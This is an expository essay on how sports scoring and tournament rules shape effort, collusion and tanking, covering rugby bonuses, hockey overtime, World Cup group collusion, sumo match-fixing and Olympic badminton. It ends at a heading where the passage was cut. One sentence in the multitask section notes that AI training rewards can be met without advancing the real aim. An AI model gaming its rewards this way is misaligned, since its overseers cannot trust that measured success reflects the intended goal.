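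Fioravanti, Neme and colleagues (2019), in *Effort of rugby teams according to the bonus point system*, compared three systems: no bonuses, the four-try bonus and the three-more bonus. Both bonus systems also included a point for a narrow defeat. In their model, two teams compete to score the next try. If team A exerts effort a and team B exerts effort b, A scores it with probability

a / (a + b)

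and each unit of effort costs c. Each team's stake, written k, is the number of league points it would gain by scoring the next try rather than conceding it, plus a small fraction ε of the points it would deny its rival. In equilibrium, where neither team would do better by changing its own effort, the two teams' combined effort is

k_A × k_B / (c × (k_A + k_B))

If either team's stake is zero, the total is zero. A team with nothing to play for offers no resistance, so its opponent can score with hardly any effort. The formula therefore favours rules that give both teams something to play for.

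Suppose team A leads by two tries to none. The model counts only tries and treats a defeat by one try as narrow. The table uses ε = 0.1 and c = 1.

| Bonus system | Leading team's stake | Trailing team's stake | Combined effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four tries | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Three more than the opponent | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

Without bonuses, the next try cannot change either team's league points. Under the four-try system, the trailing team can earn a losing bonus, but the leader gains only a small benefit from denying it. Under the three-more system, the leader earns a bonus if it scores next, while the trailing team can earn a losing bonus and deny the leader its bonus. Each team then has a full point at stake, so both exert effort.

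The advantage is smaller once the leader has the bonus. At 4–1, neither team has anything at stake under the four-try system. Under the three-more system, the leader would lose its bonus by conceding a try, but the trailing team can gain only by denying the leader that bonus, and combined effort is again 0.09. At 4–0, the leader keeps its bonus even if it concedes the next try, and the model predicts no effort under any system. A moving target can therefore also stop motivating effort if one team is much stronger.

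The three-more system can also remove a losing team's reason to attack. A team losing 7–3 on tries can still earn a point for its fourth try under the four-try system, but has nothing realistic to gain under the three-more system. A team leading by three tries may protect that margin by defending. Fioravanti and colleagues' model cannot distinguish this from attacking, because effort in the model simply raises a team's chance of scoring next.

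Fioravanti and colleagues rank the three-more system first, the four-try system second and no bonuses last. They compared effort at all 64 scores in which each team has between zero and seven tries. The three-more system produced more effort than the four-try system at 16 of them, less at a few and the same at the rest. But this count gives a rare score such as 7–4 as much weight as 0–0, where every match begins. At 0–0, 1–1 and 2–2, the model predicts the most effort without bonuses, because the point for a narrow defeat makes conceding less damaging. Teams in the model also consider only the next try, so a four-try bonus does not influence a team until it has scored three. In a second version of the model, where play continues from one score to the next, the two bonus systems produced almost the same average effort per team, 0.18 under the three-more system and 0.1776 under the four-try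 system.

They then tested the ranking on 473 matches: 260 under the four-try system, 120 under the three-more system and 93 with no bonuses. Matches under the three-more system had roughly 1.9 to 2.5 more tries than matches under the four-try system, depending on the sample and the adjustments. This is a large difference for a change to a single league point. The 120 matches appear to come from one Super Rugby season, so the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that set that season apart.

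The comparison with no bonuses is less stable. In the full sample, matches without bonuses had about 1.6 fewer tries than matches under the four-try system, after adjusting for competition type and era. Among evenly matched teams they had about 0.8 more, though whether that difference was statistically significant depended on how Fioravanti and colleagues calculated the uncertainty. The data support only the first place of the three-more system, and that support comes mostly from one season, although Fioravanti and colleagues conclude that the data confirm their model.

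Organisers who want the table to show which teams are best have another reason to prefer bonuses based on margins. In *Should bonus points be included in the Six Nations Championship?*, Winchester (2014) tested which bonuses are related to a team's underlying strength. The bonus for losing by seven points or fewer was strongly related to strength, the bonus for scoring three more tries than the opponent was moderately related, and the four-try bonus had no significant relation. Winchester therefore recommended the French system for the Six Nations.

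### What a bonus draws effort away from

A bonus can also change how a team tries to win. Suppose a team with three tries is narrowly ahead near the end and wins a penalty in front of the posts. It can kick for three points or go for a fourth try. If the kick would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, it is worth 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 league points. If going for the try gives it a 30 percent chance of the bonus, that is worth 0.3 league points, so the team should go for the try. A team in the same position that already has four tries should take the kick.

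The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed such choices in general terms in 1991. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort among several activities, and the employer can measure only some of them. If effort on one activity makes the others more tiring or leaves less time for them, a stronger reward for a measured activity will draw effort away from the rest.

A simple version shows the size this effect can have. Let x be effort on a measured task that pays b per unit, and y effort on an unmeasured task that the worker values at 1 per unit, out of pride or concern for the customer. Suppose the worker maximises

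b × x + y − (x² / 2 + y² / 2 + x × y / 2)

The last term, x × y / 2, makes each task harder when the worker does more of the other. If b is 1, the worker puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If the employer raises b to 1.5, measured effort doubles to 1.33 and unmeasured effort halves to 0.33. If b is 2, the worker abandons the unmeasured task. An employer who looked only at measured output would think the larger bonus was working very well.

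Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about something unmeasurable may do best with weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, for everything else. The employer can also give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. In a case Lenten describes in The Conversation, bonuses raised the numbers they rewarded but did not serve customers. An Australian inquiry into banking heard that staff had opened children's accounts without consent to claim bonuses. Staff also sold customers insurance that was plainly unsuitable for them.

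The effect depends on the tasks competing. If effort on one made the other easier, rewarding the measured task would increase effort on both. Rugby's try bonus is probably closer to this case, because scoring tries usually helps a team win, and a win is worth four times the bonus. This may be why the evidence shows little harm from it. The risk is greater when the rewarded step can be completed without advancing the final aim, as can happen with intermediate rewards in AI training.

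### Targets without prizes

People also respond to thresholds that carry no reward. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined more than nine million marathon times and found that they bunched just under three hours. Times also bunched just under every other hour and half-hour mark the researchers considered relevant, and under many ten- and fifteen-minute marks. Prizes, Boston Marathon qualifying standards and official pacesetters could not explain this pattern.

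A target can cause bunching whether it raises or lowers effort. Slower runners may speed up to beat four hours, but faster ones may also relax because they are sure of beating it. Allen and colleagues therefore looked at the last 2.195 kilometres, and found that runners on course to finish just ahead of a round number were more likely to speed up and less likely to slow down. Pacing and planning earlier in the race also caused some of the bunching. Some runners who could no longer reach their original target aimed for a slower round number instead. In rugby, a team that has no hope of a fourth try has no smaller try bonus to aim for.

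Allen and colleagues describe several ways a round number might affect runners. The satisfaction of finishing may jump at the target, much as pay jumps when a worker earns a bonus. Alternatively, each minute may matter more to a runner who is short of the target than to one who has already beaten it. Their model could reproduce the bunching of finishing times with either effect. In a study that Palacios-Huerta reviews, Markle and colleagues asked marathon runners how satisfied they were with their times and found evidence of both effects around the runners' own goals.

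Professional baseball has a similar pattern. Pope and Simonsohn found that players near the end of a season adjust their play to finish with a batting average just above .300, a conventional mark of a good hitter. Players' future pay may depend on this number, so baseball is weaker evidence than marathons that the target is purely psychological.

A target may have less effect when someone else sets it. In *The Effect of Incentives in Nonroutine Analytical Team Tasks*, Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues ran a field experiment with more than 3,000 people and found that a bonus made teams more likely to complete an analytical task. They attribute the improvement to the reward, not to the performance threshold that came with it. Marathon runners choose their own goals and may train for months to reach them, which could explain why a round number motivates them even without a prize.

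## Points that competitors can gain by cooperating

Rugby's two bonuses changed both how teams earn league points and how many points a match produces. Under the old rule in the European Rugby Cup, the two teams always shared a total of two points. Under the new rule, they could share between four and seven.

A scoring rule is constant-sum if the opponents' points add up to the same total whatever the result, so one side can gain a point only if the other goes without it. If some results produce a higher total, both sides can do better by steering towards those results. League positions are relative, so the extra points disadvantage the other teams in the league. The opponents then have a reason to collude, which means coordinating, explicitly or tacitly, in a way that benefits them but harms third parties or undermines the organiser's aim.

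Football's three-point rule is not constant-sum either. A draw gives the two clubs two points in total, while a win for either side gives three. Two clubs that meet twice in a season would therefore get three points each by trading wins, but only two each by drawing both matches. The club that loses first must trust the other to lose later. Cooperating under ice hockey's rule requires much less trust, because both teams can collect the extra reward from a single match.

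### Hockey's overtime point

Until 1999, the National Hockey League (NHL) gave two points for a win and one for a tie. Games tied after regulation went to five minutes of overtime, and the first goal won. Shmanske and Lowenthal (2007), in *Overtime Incentives in the National Hockey League (NHL)*, explain that the league thought teams were too cautious in overtime because they feared losing the point they already had. So from the 1999–2000 season, the league let a team that lost in overtime keep its point. It also reduced each side from five skaters to four in overtime, leaving more room to attack.

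Since 2005, a shoot-out has settled any game still tied after overtime. When a game ends in normal time, the two teams receive two points in total, so evenly matched teams can expect 1.0 each. When it reaches overtime, they always receive three in total, so they can expect 1.5 each.

As in football, a level team must weigh p, its chance of winning by attacking, against q, its chance of losing. If a win in normal time earns w points and overtime an expected V, it should attack only if

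(w − V) × p > V × q

The table applies this to evenly matched teams under four rules. The 1999 row uses 55.5 percent, the share of overtime games that ended tied in the rule's first three seasons.

| Rule | Points for a win in normal time (w) | Expected points from overtime (V) | How many times larger p must be than q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1999 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| From 1999, with ties still possible | 2 | 1.22 | 1.6 |
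| Present rule, with shoot-outs | 2 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 3-2-1-0 scale | 3 | 1.50 | 1 |

Under the current rule, a team should attack in a tied game only if it is more than three times as likely to win in normal time as to lose. The shoot-out made this problem worse by guaranteeing a third point in every overtime game.

In *Fit to be Tied* (2004), the economist Jason Abrevaya tested the effect of the 1999 reform. *Purdue prof says hockey rule changes miss the goal* (Purdue News, 2002) gives the main results, from 7,821 games between 1995 and 2002. Shots on goal rose from 3.97 to 5.46 per overtime, and the share of overtime games that ended tied fell from 71.1 percent to 55.5 percent. But the share of all games that reached overtime rose from 19.8 percent to 22.2 percent, so ties fell only from 14.1 percent of games to about 12.3 percent. If the share of games reaching overtime had not risen, ties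 would have fallen to 11 percent, so the extra overtime games cancelled about two-fifths of the improvement.

The reform changed two rules at once, and the extra space on the ice may explain much of the livelier play in overtime. It explains the increase in overtime games less well. Under the old points system, evenly matched teams would still have expected one point each from a more open overtime, so they would have had no new reason to wait for it. The increase is also unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size, though Abrevaya's comparison does not include a league that kept the old rule.

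Games between teams from different conferences (the two halves of the league) provide a further check, because teams compete for play-off places within their own conference and aren't harmed when an opponent from the other conference gains a point. A column from Carleton University reports that these games produced more ties, as the theory predicts. It also cites Gabriel Desjardins, who found that teams scored few goals in the last minutes of tied games. John Cooper, coach of the Tampa Bay Lightning, told reporters he was certain teams played to secure a point when tied late in a game, and thought the incentive was stronger in games between conferences. Peter DeBoer, then coach of the San Jose Sharks, said that in the last ten minutes any coach starts thinking about securing a point, according to the Press Herald.

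The incentive varies between teams. Abrevaya's model implied that all teams would gain by defending late in a tied game, but *The Incentive Effects of Overtime Rules in Professional Hockey* (Longley and Sankaran, 2007) disputes this. *Overtime! Rules and Incentives in the National Hockey League* (Easton and Rockerbie, 2005) also finds that the effect depends on the teams' relative quality and on whether they are in the same conference.

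To collude, competitors need a joint gain, knowledge of which result will secure it, and some way to hold each other to the bargain. Hockey teams have all three. They know a tied score is enough, and neither needs a promise from the other because attacking usually risks more than it is likely to gain for either side.

The 3-2-1-0 scale removes the joint gain from reaching overtime because every game is worth three points in total. A team gets three points for winning in normal time, two for winning in overtime or a shoot-out, one for losing in either, and none for losing in normal time. Swiss ice hockey copied the NHL's overtime changes in 2006–07 but also introduced three points for a win in normal time. Results from the two leagues support the prediction that this larger reward would offset the incentive to wait for overtime.

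This repair has a drawback when one team is ahead. Under the present rule, a leading team that concedes a late equaliser drops from two points to an expected 1.5. On the 3-2-1-0 scale it drops from three to an expected 1.5, so it has three times as much to protect. The scale could therefore encourage the defending and fouling that followed football's three-point rule. It also does no more than restore the even balance between attacking and holding on that existed before 1999.

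### Matches that send both teams through

The 1982 football World Cup gave two points for a win and one for a draw, so its scoring rule was constant-sum. But teams wanted points only to reach the next round. Two of the four teams in each group advanced, so one match could send both opponents through.

West Germany met Austria in Gijón in their group's last match. Algeria, which had played its final game the day before, had four points and a goal difference of zero. Austria had four points and a goal difference of +3, and West Germany had two points and +2. If West Germany won by one or two goals, all three teams would have four points and Algeria would go out on goal difference. West Germany scored after ten minutes. *When neither team wants to win* (Csató, 2020) reports few serious attempts to attack in the remaining 80 minutes. Algeria protested to FIFA, football's world governing body,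 without success.

FIFA responded by making all the teams in a group play their last matches at the same time, so that teams would not begin a match knowing exactly what they needed. This scheduling does not help if one result is enough whatever happens elsewhere. At the 2018 World Cup, Denmark and France both knew that a draw would put Denmark through alongside France, and they played the tournament's only goalless match. *Risk of Collusion* (Guyon, 2020) treats this as tacit collusion. The Danish coach, Age Hareide, said that his team needed one point and would have been stupid to leave space for a side so good at counter-attacking. A team might make the same choice without any regard for its opponent's interests.

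Teams can also learn the score of their group's other game during the match. Later in the same tournament, Japan was losing 1–0 to Poland when Senegal conceded a goal in that game. Japan and Senegal were then level on points, goal difference and goals scored, but Japan ranked higher because it had fewer yellow cards. Japan and Poland stopped attacking for the last 15 minutes. Poland was already out and was content with a win, while Japan was willing to risk a late goal by Senegal.

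Opponents occasionally agree openly to cooperate. Near the end of a World Cup qualifier in October 2017, Peru and Colombia were drawing 1–1, a score that suited both. Guyon cites a report in The Independent that Colombia's captain, Radamel Falcao, admitted discussing a draw with his opponents. At the 2004 European Championship, Denmark and Sweden both seemed to be trying to win, but Italy's team and supporters still complained when the match ended 2–2, a score that eliminated Italy. An honest match can therefore damage confidence in a competition if the rules give both teams a reason to want the same score.

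Csató describes a stranger case, in which neither team could qualify by winning. In the 2016 qualifiers for the European under-17 championship, the winners of eight four-team groups advanced, along with the seven best runners-up. UEFA, European football's governing body, compared the runners-up without counting their matches against the bottom team in their group. Greece and Iceland met in the last round with one point each, behind France on six and Austria on two.

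If Greece or Iceland won and Austria did not, the winner would finish second with four points. But the loser would finish bottom, so UEFA would ignore the win when comparing runners-up across groups. The winner would then have only one point and no goals, behind Poland, the weakest runner-up elsewhere. If Greece and Iceland drew 2–2 and Austria lost, all three would have two points, and Austria would finish bottom because the other two had scored more goals in the matches among the three. The draw would then count, and its two goals would put the group's runner-up ahead of Poland. Disciplinary points, or drawing lots if those were equal, would decide whether Greece or Iceland took second place.

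Csató calls this forced collusion, because neither team could improve its chance of qualifying by scoring a winning goal. The teams would therefore not have needed to trust each other to keep the bargain. In 1982, by contrast, West Germany could have scored a second goal without harming itself. The teams would still have been rivals over cards, since each would have gained if the other received more. Starting with the 2020 edition, UEFA removed the joint gain by counting every match when comparing runners-up, so that a win would always count.

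### Groups of three

In January 2017 FIFA decided that the 2026 World Cup would have 48 teams in 16 groups of three, with two advancing from each. A group of three cannot hold simultaneous final matches, because one team always has to sit out. That team has already finished its matches, so the other two know exactly which results would eliminate it.

Guyon worked out when this would give them an opportunity to collude. Team A is vulnerable if it has drawn both matches, if it has one draw and one defeat, or if it has one win and one defeat with a goal difference of zero or worse. Suppose that the teams are equally strong and that each has a probability p of winning any match. The chance of an opportunity is

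(1 − 2p)² + 2p(1 − 2p) + 2p²g

where g is the chance that a team with one win and one defeat has a goal difference of zero or worse. If p is 0.375 and g is 0.6, the three terms are 0.063, 0.188 and 0.169, for a total of about 42 percent. Across 16 such groups, at least one opportunity would be almost certain.

World Cup groups are rarely so even. In Guyon's example of a typical group, which uses plausible but invented probabilities, the risk is about 15 percent if the strongest team plays the first two matches and around 50 percent otherwise. A strong team will often have qualified after those two matches, so the other two teams can't gain by colluding to eliminate it. Even with this match order, an average of 2.3 groups would offer an opportunity to collude. The order is also unfair, because only the team that plays the first two matches can be the victim. These are probabilities that teams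 will be tempted to collude, and many would presumably resist.

FIFA considered banning draws and settling level matches by a penalty shoot-out. Giving the shoot-out winner three points and the loser none would reduce the risk of collusion in Guyon's typical group from 15 percent to about 10 percent. But a team that had already secured first place could then lose a shoot-out on purpose to eliminate team A, without hurting its own position. Palacios-Huerta had instead recommended three points for a win, two for a shoot-out win, one for a shoot-out loss and none for a loss, expecting the greater variety of points totals to reduce collusion. Guyon found that this scale lowered the overall risk slightly less than giving the shoot-out winner all three points, and still allowed deliberate shoot-out defeats. Every match awards three points in total under this scale, but two teams can still gain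 by eliminating a third.

The Japan Times (2022) reported that by December 2022 FIFA was reconsidering its plan, partly because of possible unsporting behaviour. Guajardo and Krumer (2023), in *Are 104 games the way forward for the 2026 FIFA World Cup?*, thought the risk of collusion in the last match of each group was perhaps the most important criticism. FIFA then chose 12 groups of four, which requires 104 matches instead of 80. Troyano (2023), in *A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments*, argues that this format has organisational disadvantages and is less fair, but carries less risk of collusion. A biographical note to Guyon's *Vinicius fortune* credits Guyon's research with prompting the change, though many others had criticised the plan by then.

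### Third-placed teams at the 2026 World Cup

The top two teams from each of the twelve groups filled only 24 of the 32 knockout places, so the eight best third-placed teams also advanced. The groups finished on different days, so teams in later groups knew more about what a third-placed team would need to advance. Nee (2026), in *Scotland is a victim of a hidden unfair advantage*, complained that the format had compromised the group stage, citing Scotland, South Korea and Senegal.

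This rule contributed to a suspect match on 27 June, when Algeria met Austria with three points each. A draw would send both through, Austria in second place and Algeria in third, and eliminate Iran, which had finished third in another group and needed either side to win. Holding the group's matches simultaneously did not protect a team from another group. Afrik-Foot's *Algérie 3-3 Autriche* (2026) reports that everyone had expected a friendly 0–0.

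The match finished 3–3. Skretta (2026), in *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw*, writes that Algeria looked content to run down the clock at 2–2, until Riyad Mahrez scored with about a minute of stoppage time left. That goal would have eliminated Austria, but Sasa Kalajdzic equalised moments later. Pardon (2026), in *malgré un scénario dingue* on the French site Foot Mercato, writes that the match descended into caricature after the second-half cooling break.

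Mahrez's goal for Algeria left Austria seconds from elimination, which is hard to reconcile with an arranged draw. Algeria did not need the goal. According to Europe Sun's *Austria get last-minute equalizer vs. Algeria to reach round of 32*, a win would have matched Algeria against Spain, the European champions, while the draw matched it against Switzerland. These reports are more consistent with a temporary truce that Mahrez broke, though they do not establish that there was one. The third-place rule did let both teams gain from a draw, and it cast suspicion on a match that nobody has shown to be fixed.

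Organisers can weaken the knowledge condition more directly by adding uncertainty. *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments* (Csató, 2024) describes two proposals by Stronka for groups of three. Random tie-breaking separates teams level on points by a lottery that favours the one with the better goal difference, so two opponents can't be sure that a particular score will eliminate the third team. With dynamic scheduling, organisers decide the order of later matches after seeing earlier results, which lets them avoid some of the final pairings that risk collusion. Stronka found that both could substantially reduce the risk of collusion. But the lottery would sometimes eliminate the team with the better goal difference, which supporters may find harder to accept than an occasional dull draw.

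### Sumo and favours returned later

Both football teams in these matches got their reward immediately. In sumo, one wrestler may have to lose today and trust his opponent to return the favour at a later tournament. Judges who trade votes also have to trust each other to keep the deal.

When Duggan and Levitt's *Winning Isn't Everything* was published in 2002, the 66 sumo wrestlers in the elite divisions each fought 15 bouts in a tournament. A wrestler with eight or more wins was sure to rise in the rankings, and one with seven or fewer fell. An ordinary win was worth about three places, but the eighth was worth about 11. Suppose a wrestler with a 7-7 record meets one with an 8-6 record on the last day. The first gains about 11 places by winning, while the second gives up only about three by losing. If the first wrestler wins, the two gain about eight places between them, and other wrestlers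 move down. Duggan and Levitt estimated that a place was worth roughly $3,000 a year, so the joint gain was about $24,000.

"Winning Isn't Everything: Corruption in Sumo Wrestling" examined more than 32,000 bouts between January 1989 and January 2000. If every bout were an even contest, 19.6 percent of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. In fact, 12.2 percent finished with seven and 26.0 percent with eight. On day 15, the last day, wrestlers with a 7–7 record won roughly 75 percent of the time against opponents who were not also 7–7, instead of the expected 50 percent. The advantage for wrestlers who could still finish with either a winning or a losing record was about 15 percentage points on day 14 and 11 on day 13, and had disappeared by day 11.

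Wrestlers on 7–7 also have more reason to try hard, so these win rates alone do not establish match-fixing. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked at the next time the same two wrestlers met. The wrestler who had won the crucial bout did about 10 percentage points worse than in the surrounding meetings, and the effect was gone by the meeting after that. Wrestlers who had lost the crucial bout showed no comparable dip. A returned favour can explain why the winner did unusually badly against the same opponent months later, whereas his extra effort to get an eighth win cannot easily explain it.

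The pattern also extended to stables, the training houses where wrestlers live. A wrestler who needed a win was more likely to get it if wrestlers from either stable who needed a win did well in other bouts between the two stables. When their win rate was 10 percentage points higher, his was about 3 points higher. If one stable simply had better technique or tried harder, it should also have done well when the other stable's wrestlers needed the win. The result therefore suggests an arrangement between stables, which could punish a wrestler who failed to return a favour.

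Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the allegedly corrupt wrestlers met and one needed the win, he won 26 percentage points more often than usual. In bouts involving a wrestler named as clean, the win rate of the wrestler who needed the win did not differ significantly from usual. Extra effort alone probably does not explain this pattern, because effort should not depend on whether an insider had accused the opponent.

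Some of the other evidence is weaker. The advantage vanished in tournaments held while the media were investigating match-fixing, but there were only three of them. It also vanished when the opponent was in contention for a prize. This fits collusion, since he would have had more to lose, but he may also have been trying harder. Under the theory of repeated games, wrestlers who met often should have colluded more, but they did not seem to. Even so, the later reversals and the pattern between stables are strong evidence against extra effort as the main explanation. In 2011 the sumo association cancelled a tournament after police found text messages in which wrestlers had arranged bouts.

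Duggan and Levitt calculate that wrestlers returned only about two-thirds of their extra wins at the next meeting. They suspect that cash made up the difference but have no direct evidence. Football teams may also trade wins. Csató cites a study by Elaad and colleagues, who found that in more corrupt countries, teams in danger of relegation were more likely to win their last match of the season and then lose to the same opponent the following year.

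The simplest repair is to make the eighth win worth about as much as any other, which would remove most of the wrestlers' joint gain from fixing a bout. Duggan and Levitt suggest that organisers might resist this because the threshold makes otherwise unimportant bouts interesting. More scrutiny and rewards for whistle-blowers would discourage the bargain itself, since a wrestler will be less willing to lose on purpose if his partner may expose him.

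### Agreed draws in chess

Chess gives one point for a win and half a point to each player for a draw, so every game awards one point in total. Two evenly matched players each expect half a point on average from a hard game and receive the same from a quick draw. But the quick draw removes the risk of losing and saves their energy for other opponents, so both can still gain at the expense of the rest of the field.

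The American Bobby Fischer accused the Soviet players of fixing the 1962 Candidates Tournament in Curaçao, which chose the challenger for the world chess championship. Fischer had finished fourth. Three Soviet players, Tigran Petrosian, Paul Keres and Efim Geller, drew all 12 of their games against one another, many of them in few moves. The draws alone do not prove an agreement, because three cautious players of similar strength might each have preferred to rest.

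In *Did the Soviets Collude?* (2009), the economists Charles Moul and John Nye compared Soviet players' results with models of competitive and collusive play, and concluded that the results fit a cartel better. In their simulations, Soviet players had about a 75 percent chance of winning all the Candidates tournaments of the period if they colluded and a 25 percent chance if they did not. A Soviet sweep was therefore quite possible without collusion, and the evidence for collusion comes more from the unusual pattern of draws than from who won.

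The international chess federation, FIDE, replaced the Candidates Tournament with a series of knockout matches from 1965. This removed the joint gain, because two players in a knockout match cannot both advance and have no other opponents to save their energy for. FIDE had also tried banning agreed draws before move 30. Such a ban reduces the gain by making a draw more tiring, but players can still choose a harmless opening or repeat positions to reach a draw. Under the stricter Sofia rules, which a tournament in Bulgaria introduced in 2005, players may not offer each other draws at all and need the arbiter's consent to stop, but they can still repeat positions. Some tournaments have instead adopted football's three points for a win, which penalizes both players for a draw but gives them the same reason as football clubs to trade wins.

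## Tournament formats in which losing pays

A sumo wrestler who throws a bout needs a partner who will repay him, but some tournament formats make losing worthwhile on its own. Tanking means deliberately losing or underperforming to gain a later advantage. Leagues that give their weakest teams the earliest draft picks accept some risk of tanking in order to balance the teams, but many championships reward losing unintentionally.

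### What incentive compatibility requires

A format is incentive compatible if no competitor can ever gain by performing worse. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (2018) defines this property precisely for football and calls it strategy-proofness. A team can manipulate a qualification system if, for some complete set of results, conceding more goals in its own matches would improve its position in the qualification, with all other scores unchanged. A system is strategy-proof if no set of results lets any team do this.

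The definition holds all other results fixed, so it covers only what a competitor can gain alone. A format can therefore pass the test and still encourage collusion, as happens with a single group from which two teams advance. The definition is also strict, because one possible set of results, however unlikely, is enough to fail a format.

Badzine's *Round Robin, a cycle of controversies?* takes a broader principle from mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people who act strategically. Under this principle, losing a match should never improve a team's chances of winning the tournament, even if the gain is only probable. Dagaev and Sonin (2013), in *Winning by Losing*, distinguish probable gains from certain ones. A team that loses to avoid a strong opponent only improves its odds, but under some rules a team is certain to qualify if it loses and certain not to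 if it wins.

### Olympic badminton in 2012

The women's doubles in London began with 16 pairs in four groups of four. The top two in each group advanced to a knockout stage, for which the organisers had fixed the bracket in advance. In one half, the winner of Group A would play the runner-up of Group C, and the winner of Group B the runner-up of Group D. In the other half, the winner of Group C would play the runner-up of Group A, and the winner of Group D the runner-up of Group B. Pairs in different halves could meet only in the final.

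According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Olympics*, the trouble began when Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei of China, the second-ranked pair in the world, lost to a Danish pair and finished second in Group D. This put them in the same half of the draw as the winner of Group A.

Later that day, the top-ranked pair, Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, also of China, played Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na of South Korea in Group A. Both pairs had won their first two matches and were sure to advance. As Slate (2012) explains, the winner would probably face Tian and Zhao on the way to the final, while the loser would have an easier route. Wang and Yu had another reason to lose, because two Chinese pairs in different halves of the draw could win both gold and silver. Both pairs served into the net, and no rally in the first game lasted more than four shots. The Koreans won 21–14, 21–11.

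This gave the pairs in Group C a reason to lose as well. Ha Jung-eun and Kim Min-jung of South Korea were about to play Meiliana Jauhari and Greysia Polii of Indonesia, and both pairs had already qualified. The winner would now meet Wang and Yu in the quarter-finals, and a defeat there would rule out even a bronze medal, as Now I Know points out. The South Korean coach said instead that his pairs wanted to avoid each other. That does not fit the second match, because the loser was due to play the South Korean pair that had just won Group A.

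The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs the next day for "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and for conduct detrimental to the sport. The code required best efforts, so the players had broken a written rule rather than gamed the rules in the strict sense. But the format had created a conflict between their duty to try in each match and their interest in winning the tournament. Other pairs from the same groups replaced them, and a Canadian pair that had lost all three of its group matches finished fourth. Tian and Zhao won the gold medal.

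Football's remedy of playing a group's last matches at the same time would not have worked here. Kendall and Lenten note that the other two pairs in each group were already out, so their results could not affect who finished first. Playing the last matches of all four groups together would have hidden where Tian and Zhao would finish, but would have meant eight matches at once in one arena.

A similar case arose in football in 1998, when Indonesia and Thailand met at a South-East Asian championship. Both had already reached the semi-finals, and the group winner would have to travel to another city to play the hosts, Vietnam. Csató recounts that an Indonesian defender, Mursyid Effendi, deliberately scored an own goal, and that FIFA banned him from international football for life.

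It is rarely this clear that a team meant to lose. At basketball's 2014 World Cup, Australia rested key players against Angola and lost 91–83 after leading 42–29 at half-time. The defeat meant that Australia could not face the United States until the semi-finals, instead of the quarter-finals. An investigation cleared Australia of tanking. The team lost its next match to Turkey by a point, so it did not reach the quarter-finals, where the easier route would have helped.

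### An own goal in Barbados

A format can also reward a team for conceding a goal in a match it is trying to win. According to Yates's *Losing to Win*, the organisers of the 1994 Caribbean Cup abolished draws to make qualifying matches livelier. Any match level after 90 minutes went to extra time, where a golden goal won the match and counted as two.

On 27 January Barbados played Grenada in the last match of a three-team group, and only the group winner would advance. Barbados had lost 1–0 to Puerto Rico, and Grenada had beaten Puerto Rico 2–0. If Barbados won, all three teams would have three points, and goal difference would decide the group. Barbados needed to win by two goals, which would leave it on +1 and Grenada on 0. If it won by only one, Grenada would advance with a goal difference of +1 to Barbados's 0.

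Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. At 2–1, Barbados was winning the match but would be eliminated from the tournament. The team tried for a third goal for a few minutes. Then, in the 87th minute, the defender Terry Sealey exchanged passes with his goalkeeper and put the ball into his own net. A 2–2 draw would give Barbados up to half an hour of extra time, in which one goal would count double and produce a 4–2 win, the two-goal margin it needed.

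The own goal was a much better option for Barbados. If each side scored at an average rate of 1.25 goals per 90 minutes, Barbados had about a 4 percent chance of scoring in the last three minutes and about a 28 percent chance of scoring first in extra time. The own goal was therefore worthwhile if Barbados had more than a one-in-seven chance of keeping the score level until the 90th minute.

Grenada's players soon saw that a goal in either net would send them through. A goal for Grenada would win the match 3–2, and an own goal would lose it 3–2, a narrow enough defeat for them to advance. Barbados had to defend both goals for the last three minutes. Barbados succeeded, scored in extra time and qualified. FIFA cleared the team of wrongdoing because it had followed the rules, and the organisers dropped the double-goal rule after the tournament.

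The own goal made sense only because a goal in extra time counted double. If such a goal had counted once, Barbados could have won by at most one goal after drawing level, which was no better than the 2–1 lead it already had.

### How many teams may advance

In a single round-robin tournament, where every team plays every other, a team can never finish higher by losing if the ranking method is monotonic. Dagaev and Sonin call a method monotonic if it ranks one team above another whenever the first has at least as many wins, and at least as many wins and draws combined, with more of at least one of the two. Losing can still help a team when a lower finish brings some advantage, usually because of what comes next.

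*Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?* (Pauly, 2014), written after the badminton scandal, models tournaments in which the top two in each group advance to the next round. It proves that no such tournament can be strategy-proof while also meeting a set of reasonable conditions.

In *Strategic manipulation in tournament games*, Vong (2017) models tournaments in which groups of players meet in pairwise matches at each stage and the higher-ranked players in each group qualify for the next. Every player wants to go as far as possible, yet a player may gain by making no effort in some matches, even if effort is no burden. Vong found that letting only the top player in each group advance is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee full effort and a ranking that nobody can manipulate.

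If only one player advances, anyone who gives up first place is eliminated, and a player who has already secured it cannot choose a later opponent by helping a rival advance. If two advance, a player can give up first place for an easier route. They can also influence which rival advances with them, for example by losing to a weak one so that a strong one is eliminated.

Csató applies Vong's condition to tournaments with a fixed knockout bracket, and argues that a random draw gives every team a reason to win, because group winners are stronger on average than runners-up. But a random draw does not stop a team from helping a weak rival to qualify. A developers' blog at Microsoft (2012) also notes that a team may benefit from losing a group match even if the organisers randomise the knockout stage.

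The definition assumes that other results stay fixed, which can hide a further problem. Krumer, Megidish and Sela studied groups of four equally strong players competing for two equal prizes, with no later stage. In their model, players choose how hard to try in each match, and the effort counts against them whether they win or lose. Depending on the first-round results, a player may do better by losing in the second round. Losing could not improve the player's rank if the other results stayed fixed, so the gain must come from changes in how hard everyone tries afterwards. Formal strategy-proofness therefore does not guarantee full effort.

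Vong's condition, that only the group winner advances, does not guarantee a sound format if the scoring rule for matches is faulty. Barbados's group met the condition but had a faulty scoring rule.

### A team that must lose to qualify

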